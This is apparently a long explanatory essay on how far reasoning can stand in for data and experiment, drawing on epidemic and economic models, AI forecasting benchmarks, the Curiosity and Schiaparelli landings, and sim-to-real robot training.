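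The AI can guess the employee's password much better than chance, because people prefer passwords made of words and names, and leaked lists show which ones are common. After a week of conversation, it could probably also tell the employee's native language, age and education. titotal expects the returns to diminish quickly after that. An angry reply might come from a bad-tempered person, or from a patient one who was just shouted at by their boss or kept awake by a car alarm. To tell which, the AI would have to know what else had happened that day.

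titotal then makes the task seem easier. The AI finds a note saying that the password is the name of the employee's first cat. But the employee's parents adopted the cat from somebody else, who had already named it. The name therefore depends on the taste of a stranger who met the parents once, 20 years ago, and has almost no correlation with anything in the chat. By the data-processing inequality, no analysis of the chat can extract more about the name than the chat contains.

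The AI would still have a prior, drawn from old records of what people call their cats. If the most popular name belongs to 1 cat in 100, guessing that name succeeds 1 percent of the time, and knowing the country and the decade might improve the odds a little. To do better, the AI needs a record of this particular cat, such as a vet's bill or a caption on a family photograph, or it has to ask for the name.

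Prior knowledge gives no reason to favor one random password over another. If each character is equally likely to be any of the 36 lowercase letters and digits, it holds log₂ 36 = 5.17 bits, so ten characters hold about 52 bits. There are 3.7 × 10¹⁵ such strings, and a reasoner who has observed nothing connected with the right one is no more likely than a child to guess it, whatever the reasoner's ability. If the lock allows repeated attempts, each failure is an observation that rules out one string. At a million attempts a second, finding the password this way would take about 58 years on average.

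## Epidemics, economies and world events

An epidemic spreads through the contacts of millions of people, and nobody can predict well what any one of them will do. Modellers seldom have to, because many differences between people cancel in a large population, as they do in a survey. In 1927 William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published an epidemic model with only two parameters, and many later models build on it. The model divides the population into people who can still catch the disease (S), people who are infectious (I) and people who have recovered and are immune (R). As shares of the population, these change as follows:

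dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

Here β is the number of people an infectious person would infect per day if everyone else could catch the disease, and γ is the share of infectious people who recover each day. An infection lasts 1/γ days on average, so at the start each infectious person infects an average of R₀ = β/γ others. The disease can spread widely only if R₀ is above 1.

Dividing the first equation by the third gives dS/dR = −R₀S, so S = e^(−R₀R) if almost nobody is immune at the start. When the epidemic is over, I = 0. If z is the share of people who caught the disease, then R = z and S = 1 − z, which gives

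z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

In the SIR model of epidemics, a single number, R₀, determines what share of the population eventually catches the disease. R₀ is the transmission rate β divided by the recovery rate γ. About 58 percent of the population is infected if R₀ is 1.5, and about 80 percent if it is 2. Doubling both β and γ makes the epidemic run twice as fast but infects just as many people, because R₀ stays the same.

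### Estimating R₀

Nobody can yet calculate R₀ from a virus's genes, and R₀ also depends on how often people meet. Early case counts don't determine it either. While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow as e^((β−γ)t), so the counts give the difference between β and γ, but the final size of the epidemic depends on their ratio, R₀. If cases double every four days, β − γ is 0.173 per day. If people are infectious for 5 days, R₀ is then 1.87 and 76 percent eventually catch the disease. If they are infectious for 10 days, R₀ is 2.73 and 92 percent catch it. The early curves are identical, so telling the two epidemics apart requires other data, such as records of who infected whom and when.

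An error in R₀ matters more when R₀ is just above 1 than when it is near 3. As R₀ goes from 1.1 to 1.2, the share infected rises from 18 to 31 percent, but from 3.0 to 3.1 it rises by less than one percentage point.

Death counts are ambiguous in a similar way. A thousand deaths could result from 100,000 infections with a fatality rate of 1 percent, or from a million with a rate of 0.1 percent. In a city of two million, the epidemic would have barely begun in the first case and be half over in the second. *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous* describes this difficulty early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when studies appeared quickly but disagreed about the virus's fatality ratio and other characteristics.

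A forecast based on R₀ also holds only if people go on behaving as before. If R₀ is 2 and everyone halves their contacts, the epidemic stops growing, and people may cut their contacts because they have heard a forecast. Some newer models include such reactions, which adds parameters. *The impact of human behavioral adaptation stratified by immune status* applies one of these models to South Korea's wave of early 2022. Nobody had observed how many people were carrying the virus on the first day, so the modellers inferred the number by scaling up the reported cases. Where they lacked reliable data on a parameter, they tried values up to 25 percent above and below their assumption.

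### The record in COVID-19

In March 2020 Neil Ferguson and his colleagues at Imperial College London simulated households, schools and workplaces in detail to estimate what would happen if nobody changed their behaviour. With R₀ = 2.4, they predicted that 81 percent of people in Great Britain would catch the virus and about 510,000 would die. The formula above gives 88 percent for the same R₀, so the detail changed the total only modestly. The detail was needed to compare measures such as closing schools and isolating the sick, which the three equations do not distinguish.

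The estimate of 510,000 deaths was never tested, because people and governments reacted. In 2021 Wouter Edeling and others found that 19 of the simulation's 940 parameters affected its results most, much as in the sloppy models of cells. The simulation could magnify uncertainty in these inputs up to threefold in its output. Even with this uncertainty included, it matched the recorded deaths poorly, which suggests that its structure or its assumptions about policy were also flawed.

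Fitting a curve without modeling how the disease spreads could also fail badly. In early April 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle fitted a curve to deaths in places where the first wave had already peaked, and projected about 60,000 American deaths by August. The actual toll passed that number before the end of April.

Most forecasts of the pandemic went to a common archive, so their accuracy can be compared. *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports that the archive held over 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. Its organisers combined the models' forecasts into an ensemble every week. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 27 of the models on deaths. About a third did no better than a baseline that assumed deaths would stay at their latest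 level. The ensemble was the most consistently accurate, but even good forecasts were less accurate further ahead, with errors three to five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week.

An ensemble helps because some errors cancel. If the errors of N models all have a typical size σ and a correlation ρ with one another, their average has a typical error of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If the models' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging 20 models reduces the error from σ to 0.72σ, and averaging infinitely many reduces it only to 0.71σ. All the models share the remaining error, for example because none of them includes data on a new variant.

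The errors that COVID-19 models shared were largest when forecasts were most needed. Velma Lopez and others reported in 2024 that, as the Delta and Omicron waves grew, ranges meant to contain the true number of cases 95 percent of the time did so less than half the time. Cases are harder to predict than deaths because deaths follow reported cases by several weeks. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) found that models with accurate central estimates did not necessarily have accurate uncertainty ranges.

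Choosing between two plans can be easier than predicting the outcome of either. In the summer of 2020, Cornell University had to decide whether to teach on campus or online. *Modeling for COVID-19 college reopening decisions* reports that the predictions were sensitive to several parameters that nobody had measured accurately for students, so the modellers ran their simulation with 2,000 combinations of plausible values. They concluded that teaching on campus might well cause fewer infections, because many students would return to town either way and the university could require regular tests only for those enrolled on campus. An unfavourable parameter value usually makes both plans look worse, so it changes the comparison less than it changes either forecast.

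### The Lucas critique

Long before COVID-19, economists had faced the problem that people's reactions can make predictions wrong. In what is now called the Lucas critique, the American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a model's coefficients fitted under one policy may be wrong under another, because people change their behaviour when they expect the policy to change.

His argument applies to the relation between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that unemployment u depends on how far inflation π exceeds the rate πᵉ that people expected when they agreed on wages (all in percent):

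u = 5 − 0.5(π − πᵉ)

Unexpected inflation makes labour cheap, so firms hire more people. For many years, the central bank keeps inflation near 2 percent, and everybody expects 2 percent. An economist who plots the yearly figures then finds the line

u = 6 − 0.5π

The government uses this line to predict that 6 percent inflation would bring unemployment down to 3 percent. That may work briefly, but once people expect 6 percent inflation, unemployment returns to 5 percent while inflation stays at 6 percent. Neither parameter in the true equation has changed. The fitted line failed because its first number included the old expectation of 2 percent inflation, and more data from the quiet years would only have made the economist more confident in the line.

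Inflation and unemployment rose together in the United States in the 1970s. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had warned of this in the late 1960s by reasoning about what workers and firms would come to expect. They had the same data as everyone else, so their warning is one of the better examples in the social sciences for the view that prediction needs only a few constants. But their reasoning predicted only the direction of the change, and economists still had to estimate its size from data.

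### Forty-one parameters for an economy

Many economists responded to Lucas by building models from the aims of households and firms, which they hoped would stay the same when policy changed. Central banks use such models, called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, alongside larger statistical models and staff judgement. Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published a standard example for the United States in 2007. They fixed five of its 41 parameters in advance, including the share of machines and buildings that wears out each quarter (2.5 percent). They estimated the other 36 from seven quarterly data series for 1966 to 2004, including output, wages, inflation and interest rates.

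That is only about 1,100 numbers, and many of them move together, so Smets and Wouters also gave each parameter a prior. For the probability that a firm leaves its price unchanged in a given quarter, they centred the prior on 0.5. Fitting the model to the data raised the estimate to about 0.66, which means that a price lasts about three quarters on average.

The usual statistical alternative is a vector autoregression, which predicts every series from recent values of all of them and uses almost no economic theory. With seven series and four past quarters of each, it has 7 × (7 × 4 + 1) = 203 fitted coefficients. Smets and Wouters reported that their model, which uses theory in place of most of these coefficients, forecast about as well as vector autoregressions, and often better a year or more ahead.

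But when Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak tested this kind of model in 2010 on the calm years before the financial crisis, it predicted inflation and growth very poorly, as did statistical methods and the Federal Reserve's own staff. Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian had shown in 2001 that models based on unemployment predicted American inflation no better than assuming that next year's rate would equal last year's.

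Edge and Gürkaynak pointed out that poor forecasts are not necessarily evidence against the model. If a central bank sees inflation coming and prevents it, the only changes left are those it did not foresee. Similarly, the better a household thermostat works, the less the weather forecast helps predict tomorrow's indoor temperature. A wrong model would also forecast badly when a central bank does this, so forecast accuracy can't be used then to distinguish good models from bad ones.

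The parameters are probably also less stable than Lucas's followers hoped. In 2007 Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez let them vary over time and found that those for how often firms change prices moved with inflation. This makes sense because a shop that reprices once a year when inflation is 2 percent would lose too much money doing so at 20 percent. The probability of 0.66 is therefore partly a result of the policy of those decades, and predicting the effects of a very different policy requires data from a place that has tried one.

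### A forecast from 1930

World events have no accepted equations at all, only precedents. A language model that has read nothing recent can show how far precedents reach. The developers of talkie, the model trained on English text from before 1931, gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. For each one, they measured surprisingness, the number of bits per byte of text:

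surprisingness = −log₂ p / number of bytes

where p is the probability that the model assigns to the description. According to *Introducing talkie*, the average rises after the 1930 cutoff, especially for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levels off.

This is weak evidence about foresight, because a sentence can be improbable for several reasons. A description of a moon landing contains words and names that were rare or unknown in 1930, so the model would assign it a low probability even if it rated a moon landing as likely. The levelling off may only mean that the vocabularies of 1970 and 2010 are about equally improbable under the model. A better test would compare pairs of sentences with the same words, one true and one false, such as "Germany invades Poland" and "Poland invades Germany". Text from after the cutoff also leaked into the training data, and the developers report that talkie can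 produce some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. This leak could make the 1940s look more predictable than they were.

The model's explicit forecasts were mixed. The Decoder, in *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, reports that talkie rated a second world war unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". It also named China and Japan as a possible flashpoint, and Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931. For 2026, it described steamships that take ten days from London to New York. The fastest liners already crossed the Atlantic in under five days in 1929, so the answer probably comes more from the many Victorian books in the training data than from reasoning about trends. A larger model might do much better with the same records.

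Even an excellent reasoner might not have been able to foresee the twentieth century. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) cites a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of newspaper readers. It also quotes a thought experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein about how history would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Nobody in the 1870s could have predicted which sperm would reach an egg. But by 1930 Stalin ruled the Soviet Union and Hitler led the second-largest party in the German parliament, so a reasoner with talkie's cutoff had evidence that one with an earlier cutoff lacked.

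### AI systems and the best human forecasters

Over months instead of decades, some people do forecast well. Tetlock later ran a tournament on questions such as whether Greece would stay in the European Union until a certain date, and called the best participants superforecasters. Researchers usually measure accuracy by the Brier score,

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. In the first year, the superforecasters averaged about 0.125 and the other participants about 0.185 (Tetlock's own scale doubles these figures).

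Several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranks slightly above them on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, on different questions, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

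In early 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus made a more direct comparison. It combined the forecasts of its best bots into a team and compared them with those of ten professional forecasters on the same 99 questions. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bots scored −1.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. Less than a year earlier, a similar team had scored −20. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still earned more total points than any bot, though some bots lost points by skipping questions.

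On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants had predicted things such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak, the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the cup covers only four months, so the result is little evidence of how well AI systems forecast over several years.

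Part of the machines' advantage comes from how much they read. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post on the blog Telling the Future, describes how the forecasting company Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Its author, who works with Preseen, thinks judgement matters less than it seemed to, because people often use it in place of research they have no time to do. On this account, the systems do better because they use more of the available data, not because they need less.

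### Taking the news away

If that is right, the systems should do much worse without current information. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested this in *ForecastGym*, using prediction-market questions that opened in September 2026 and closed within two weeks. They saved what search engines returned while each question was still open, then gave the same pages to four language models. Without the pages, the models scored between 0.258 and 0.300 (lower is better), slightly worse than always answering 50 percent. With the pages, they scored between 0.217 and 0.244, while the market prices scored 0.176. A well-calibrated forecaster who always gave the more likely outcome 68 percent would score about 0.217, and one who gave it 77 percent would score about 0.176.

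Tao and colleagues excluded questions with a market price below 10 percent or above 90 percent, which removed many that were answerable from general knowledge. The result depends on which questions are selected. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that scored 0.116 on ForecastBench without search and 0.085 with it. Most of its lead over a forecast of 50 percent therefore came from information already in the underlying model. For football matches, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found that web access lowered the average score only from 0.535 to 0.512, on a three-outcome version of the scale where equal odds would score 0.667.

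Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, separated the effect of having new information from the effect of using it well. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an archive of over seven million articles and 330 questions about events in the first three months of 2026. The model had to name the outcome itself. It was right 17.9 percent of the time when the archive stopped in December, and 24.8 percent when new articles arrived daily and it could revise its answers. When it answered each question from scratch one day before the outcome, it was right 31.2 percent of the time. The model had access to the same articles by the end in both of the last two tests, so the difference came from how it used them. One likely reason is that it stayed too close to its earlier answers when revising.

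ForecastGym also points to missing facts as the main problem. In the cases where the models trailed the market most, a language model given the outcomes attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models lacked as to information they had misinterpreted. For one album, the search results projected first-week sales of at most 46,000, while market prices implied near certainty that sales would exceed 50,000. The album sold 61,000. The models also made clear reasoning errors. All the models had information that the Panama Canal's rules allowed at most 226 ships in a certain week, yet three of them gave a probability of 43 to 60 percent that more than 225 would pass, compared with 6 percent in the market.

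*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models recent news articles sometimes made their forecasts worse, because the models gave too much weight to rumours or the latest events. Tests on past events can exaggerate a system's skill if its searches reveal what happened. When Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the events and asked for older pages only, the results from one search engine practically revealed the answer to 92 percent of the questions. A model that used those results scored 0.080, far better than the market.

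Governments and companies usually want to know what would happen if they acted differently. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from Astral Codex Ten, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer systems may have improved. But even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, as the Lucas critique implies. If stock markets tend to fall after one party wins elections, the party's policies may be the cause, or voters may turn to that party when the economy is already weakening. A forecaster can predict what will follow a victory without knowing which explanation is right, but someone deciding how to vote needs to know.

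### Whether such systems can be modelled at all

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2022) argue that mathematical models cannot predict complex systems. They accept that such systems obey the laws of physics, but say nobody can use those laws to predict their behaviour. Their main target is artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as a person. They argue that building one would require a software copy of the human mind and brain, which would require a mathematical model able to predict the original. They hold that no such model of a complex system is possible, and compare the hope for one to the hope for a perpetual motion machine.

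Part of the argument is that a complex system's behaviour can depend on its whole history, not just the last step or two, and that averages over its past may not hold in the future. Both properties are familiar from economies, where a relation fitted to past data can fail after a change of policy.

The computer scientist William Rapaport, who works at the same university as Smith, replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that present methods fail. To prove impossibility, he argues, they would have to rule out every kind of model, including those not yet invented. He adds that they come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model, and that the experts they cite on such systems disagree with them. He also objects that they demand too much in wanting self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof,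 since a car that has fewer serious accidents than human drivers would already be useful.

The second objection seems decisive for forecasting. The atmosphere is a complex system by most definitions, and ten-day weather forecasts are useful without being exact. The ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were useful for a few weeks ahead. Landgrebe and Smith's claim is easier to defend if they mean exact predictions over long periods. But people cannot make such predictions either, so the claim would not show that a machine could not match people.

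It is still unclear how much better than people a forecaster could become. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that although prediction has real limits, there is no reason to think humans are near them. In ForecastGym, the market's score of 0.176 (lower is better) shows that public and private information together allowed better forecasts than the AI systems made. Nobody knows how much lower a perfect reasoner could have scored with the same information, because there is no way yet to tell whether an event that everybody missed could have been foreseen.

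## Machines built or trained with few real trials

Nobody can rerun an election or an epidemic to check a model of it. Engineers can usually build a machine and see whether it works, but for some machines each trial takes years or wrecks the machine. Their builders have a strong reason to replace experiments with thought, so the experiments they still run are a good guide to what thought can't replace.

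*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* is a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. They begin by accepting that a mind that thinks very quickly will spend most of its time waiting for experiments, just as a faster vehicle shortens only the travelling part of a shopping trip. If the trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback, a car ten times as fast as the horse shortens it to 1.2 hours, which is only 2.5 times as fast. No car can make the trip more than three times as fast, because the other hour isn't spent travelling.

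Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a better thinker needs fewer and shorter experiments. It may notice that old observations already contain the answer, or find a quicker test that is nearly as reliable. It can test many things in one experiment and separate the results afterwards. It can build better tools, such as a single bacterium that makes a set of candidate drugs, so that a laboratory handles only one order. Or it can take its ten best guesses and build a device that works whichever of them is true.

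They also suggest running many crude tests at once instead of one careful test. If each crude test is right 70 percent of the time, the majority verdict of 25 is right about 98 percent of the time. This holds only if the tests do not share errors, and the COVID-19 models did share them. Tests on cells in a dish, for example, would all miss that the liver breaks a drug down, however many were run.

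Yudkowsky and Soares also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its 15-year schedule because better methods and machines let researchers do most of the work in the last two years. Those improvements sped up the reading of the genome's three billion letters, but they did not let anyone deduce the letters without reading them.

### One faulty part among a thousand

Suppose one of 1,000 parts is faulty, and an engineer can test any group of parts together and learn whether the faulty one is among them. Testing the parts one by one takes up to 999 tests. If the engineer tests 500 together, either result rules out half of the parts. Further halving leaves 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, so ten tests are enough.

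No method can guarantee the answer in nine tests. Each test has two possible results, so nine tests have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of results, too few to tell 1,000 cases apart. An engineer who runs no tests has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly.

Old records can reduce the number of tests further. If 90 percent of past failures came from eight particular parts, the engineer should first test those eight as a group. Finding the fault then takes three more tests if it is among them and ten more if it isn't, so the average is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 11 = 4.7 tests.

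If the items can be divided, as blood samples can, the ten tests can run at the same time. A laboratory gives each sample a ten-digit binary number. The first test pools every sample whose first digit is 1, the second pools every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. If exactly one sample is infected, the ten results give the digits of its number in order, with 1 for a positive test and 0 for a negative one.

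Halving works only if the engineer has the right list of possible causes. If the machine fails only when two particular parts are used together, there are 499,500 possible pairs, and finding the right one takes at least 19 tests. If the cause is a mistake in the assembly instructions, no test of the parts will reveal it.

### Relativity and the GPS clocks

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity as an example of an answer that was already in old data. They write that scientists took eight years to test the theory on new data, by photographing starlight bending around the Sun during the eclipse of 1919. In their view, the delay did not block any real progress, because the theory already explained Mercury's orbit. They think scientists insist on new observations mainly to protect themselves against hindsight and cheating, and that a careful reasoner could do without this protection.

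The wait for a measurement was eight years only if counted from 1911, four years before Einstein finished the theory. In 1911 he used an early version to calculate that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by a little under 0.9 arcseconds, half the correct value. Rain and then war stopped astronomers from measuring the bending at eclipses in 1912 and 1914. By the time anyone succeeded, Einstein had corrected his prediction without any measurement of starlight, a good example of reasoning replacing an experiment. But anyone who relied on his 1911 reasoning would have been wrong by a factor of two, and astronomers might have discovered the error in 1912 if the weather had been clear.

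Yudkowsky and Soares use GPS satellites as an example of building for two possibilities. According to relativity, a clock in a GPS orbit gains about 38 microseconds a day on a clock on the ground, and light travels 11 kilometres in that time. They write that the satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that did not. The physicist Neil Ashby gives a slightly different account, in which a test satellite launched in 1977 carried a correction for relativity that controllers could switch on. They left it off for about 20 days, found that the clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in a trillion, where relativity predicted 446.5, and then switched it on. The design would have worked whichever theory was right, but the engineers still needed a measurement to choose the setting.

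### A landing on Mars

Space probes are Yudkowsky and Soares's main example from engineering. Programmers try things constantly because changing software is cheap, but trials in space are very expensive. Engineers therefore spend years getting a probe exactly right, and they equip it with general-purpose instruments for experiments nobody has thought of yet.

In August 2012, a rocket-powered frame lowered NASA's rover Curiosity onto Mars on cables, a landing method nobody had used before. Engineers never tested the whole sequence on Earth, where gravity is 2.6 times as strong and the air far denser. The sequence worked the first time, and the rover landed about 2.4 kilometres from the centre of its target area.

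Engineers had simulated the descent thousands of times, but the simulations needed measured numbers. For example, a lander under a parachute stops speeding up when the drag balances its weight, so ½ρC_dAv² = mg. Solving for the speed gives

v = √(2mg/(ρC_dA))

Rough values for Curiosity are a mass of 3,000 kilograms, a gravity of 3.7 metres per second squared, an air density of 0.015 kilograms per cubic metre and a drag coefficient of 0.6. With a parachute 21.5 metres across, the speed is about 80 metres per second, so the lander also needed rockets. The formula follows from Newton's laws, but most of the numbers that went into the landing came from earlier missions and tests:

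| What engineers had to know | How they found out |
|---|---|
| Gravity of Mars | Tracking earlier spacecraft |
| Density of the air | Earlier landers and orbiters |
| Drag and strength of the parachute | High-altitude tests in 1972 for the Viking landers, then full-size tests in a wind tunnel |
| Drag of the heat shield | Wind tunnels and the Viking landings of 1976 |
| Resistance of the shield to heat | Jets of hot gas, and a capsule that returned to Earth in 2006 |
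| Thrust of the engines | Test firings |
| Accuracy of the landing radar | Flights on a helicopter and a jet |

One of these tests changed the design. The engineers had planned to use a heat-shield material that had worked on earlier Mars landers. In 2007, samples of it failed in a jet of hot gas, so they switched to the material from the returned capsule.

Other numbers could be approximate. If the air had been 20 percent thinner than expected, the lander would have fallen about 12 percent faster under its parachute. Its radar measured its height and speed on the way down, so the engines could correct for the difference.

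Feedback of this kind fails if the measurements go wrong in a way nobody planned for. Europe's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars in 2016. Its builders had included the parachute in their simulations, but with too narrow a range of motion, and after the parachute opened the lander swung more violently than they had predicted. This overloaded the sensor that measured its rotation. The computer then calculated a height below ground level and released the parachute while the lander was still about 3.7 kilometres up.

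### Robots that practise in simulation

Yudkowsky and Soares also mention AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes in simulation alone. A policy is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries various actions, and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that score higher. This takes an enormous number of attempts, many of which end in a fall, so researchers run thousands of simulated robots at once.

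*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reviews how simulated robots differ from real ones. Real joints bend and have some play, motors respond late, and parts wear out. A battery's voltage drops under load, so a real robot is weaker than its simulated copy when it accelerates hardest. A policy can also learn to exploit a simulator's errors. According to *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026), one earlier simulation gave a gripper's pads a friction coefficient of 100, so any object the gripper pressed on stayed in place, even in a grip that would be impossible in reality. This coefficient was a significant reason policies did worse on the real robot. The researchers looked for the lowest value at which a policy could still learn, and settled on 2.

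The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which means training one policy on many different simulated robots. Let ξ stand for the uncertain numbers, such as friction and mass, and let J(π, ξ) be the score of policy π on a robot with those numbers. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average score,

E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn at random from a chosen range.

*SwingBot* (2026), about a humanoid robot that swings by its arms, gives typical ranges for the numbers varied in training. The static friction of the hooks ranged from 0.4 to 2.2, limb masses varied by up to 10 percent either way, and commands took effect up to five time steps late. A policy that copes with all of these variations has a good chance of working on a real robot whose friction nobody has measured. However, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that this training prepares a robot only for changes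 in the numbers somebody chose to vary.

Policies trained this way have recently done well on real machines. *VIRAL* (2025) reports that a humanoid trained entirely in simulation walked between tables, picking up objects and putting them down, for up to 54 cycles. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) reports that another humanoid trained in simulation opened various real doors in up to 31.7 percent less time than people controlling the same robot remotely. *FetchMan* (2026) describes a humanoid that learned in simulation to fetch objects.

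*ZEST* (Sleiman, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained policies for three robots to imitate recorded or animated movements. Each skill took about ten hours of training on one graphics processor. Atlas, a humanoid of about 100 kilograms, learned to crawl, cartwheel and breakdance. A smaller humanoid climbed onto a 75-centimetre box and down again in five out of five attempts. It also succeeded whenever it started within 10 centimetres either way, the range used in training, but often failed outside that range. During a barrel roll by the four-legged robot Spot, the motion sensor overloaded in mid-air, as Schiaparelli's had, but Spot completed the roll.

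### The measurements behind a simulation

These robots' training relied on measurements, even though they did not practise in the real world. For VIRAL, researchers matched the simulated hands and cameras to the real ones. Sleiman and colleagues modelled the motors and used recordings of human movement. They write that success depends on reasonable modelling, and that nobody has yet fully automated matching a simulator to a robot.

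*Towards bridging the gap* (Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter, 2025) describes how to fit a simulation to a real robot using 20 to 60 seconds of recorded motion. The researchers hung the robot in the air so that its legs could swing freely, and recorded it while moving all its joints back and forth at increasing speed. They fitted four numbers for each joint (inertia, damping, friction and a position offset) and one delay for the whole robot, which makes 49 numbers for a robot with 12 joints. A computer replayed the same commands on 4,096 simulated copies with different guesses for these numbers, and improved the guesses until the simulated motion matched the recording.

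With these numbers fixed, policies trained without randomising the robots' own dynamics worked on real robots, although Bjelonic and colleagues still varied the ground and pushed the robots in simulation. They tested the method on three main robots and used it on ten more. One of the robots, ANYmal, used 32 percent less energy to cover a given distance than it did with the best earlier methods.

Multiplying a joint's inertia, its damping and the strength settings of its controller by the same factor doesn't change how the joint moves, just as doubling both a pendulum's mass and its drag coefficient doesn't change how it swings. The recording alone therefore could not determine all of these values, and Bjelonic and colleagues had to know the controller's settings in advance.

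*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compares two approaches for a robot that is available for only a few trials: measuring it, and training for a wide range of possibilities. The test used a simulated motor-driven pendulum, with a second simulation whose mass and length were hidden standing in for the real machine. Scores were negative, and higher was better. A policy trained on wrong guesses for both mass and length scored −771. Training on the full range of plausible values raised the score only to −749. Estimating the mass and length from ten trials raised it to −344, and using 50 trials brought almost no further gain.

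After 50 trials, the combined error in mass and length was still 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the original guesses. The policy worked well anyway, probably because control depends more on some combinations of mass and length than on each separately, as in the models of cells.

Rizvi and Tomar chose an easy case, with only two unknown numbers and a simulator that used the right equations. They expect wide ranges to be more useful when a real joint has friction or play that no choice of mass and length can reproduce. When they made the original guesses worse, wide ranges did help a policy that had no measurements.

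Real examples of the task can also fill gaps in a simulation. *Physical AI* cites an experiment in which adding simulated data to real demonstrations raised the average success rate on six real tasks from 45 to 83 percent. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a general recipe whose last steps are to test the policy on the real robot, adjust the simulator to match the results, and train again.

### Streets, wars and rockets

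A robot arm is much easier to simulate than most things people care about. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee responds to a reader who argued that the world, like chess, follows fairly simple rules, the laws of physics. The reader thought an AI could therefore practise real-world tasks in simulation, much as chess programs improve by playing against themselves. Lee accepts this for simple mechanical tasks, such as turning a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand, but argues that accurately simulating anything complex requires a lot of real data.

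Lee's main example is Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. By 2021 its software had driven 20 billion miles in simulation and 20 million on real roads, and the company used the real miles to check and improve the simulator. Lee notes that the cars crashed much less often than human drivers but had trouble with police officers directing traffic, whose behaviour is hard to simulate. When he wrote, Waymo did not yet carry passengers on freeways without a driver. It began doing so for the public in late 2025, after more than 100 million driverless miles on real roads. The cars have therefore improved since Lee wrote, but not through simulation alone.

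Lee also imagines an AI that plans an invasion of Taiwan. It would need to know where Taiwan's troops are, whether Taiwan's allies have secret weapons, and how people in the United States would react. These facts are part of the starting state, and computing can't supply them. China also can't hold practice invasions to check its simulator.

His third example is a rocket. Nobody can simulate one atom by atom, so engineers need to know how rockets fail to judge what they can safely leave out. For instance, fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course. An engineer who doesn't know this will probably neither include sloshing in the simulator nor design the tank to prevent it. This is a serious problem for the idea of replacing test flights with thought, and Schiaparelli shows that such oversights can happen even with a known part. A better reasoner might still foresee more of these failures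 than people do, since sloshing follows from the laws of fluid flow.

### Whether data would hold back fast AI progress

*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research group Forethought, takes a different approach from Lee's critics. It considers a scenario in which AI systems inside a data centre improve AI software faster and faster without much new hardware, then discusses whether those systems could learn ordinary jobs, for which they have little data. Today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many words or word fragments as a person takes in during a lifetime. Forethought expects the improved systems to find a learning method that needs no more examples than people do, since the human brain shows that such a method is possible.

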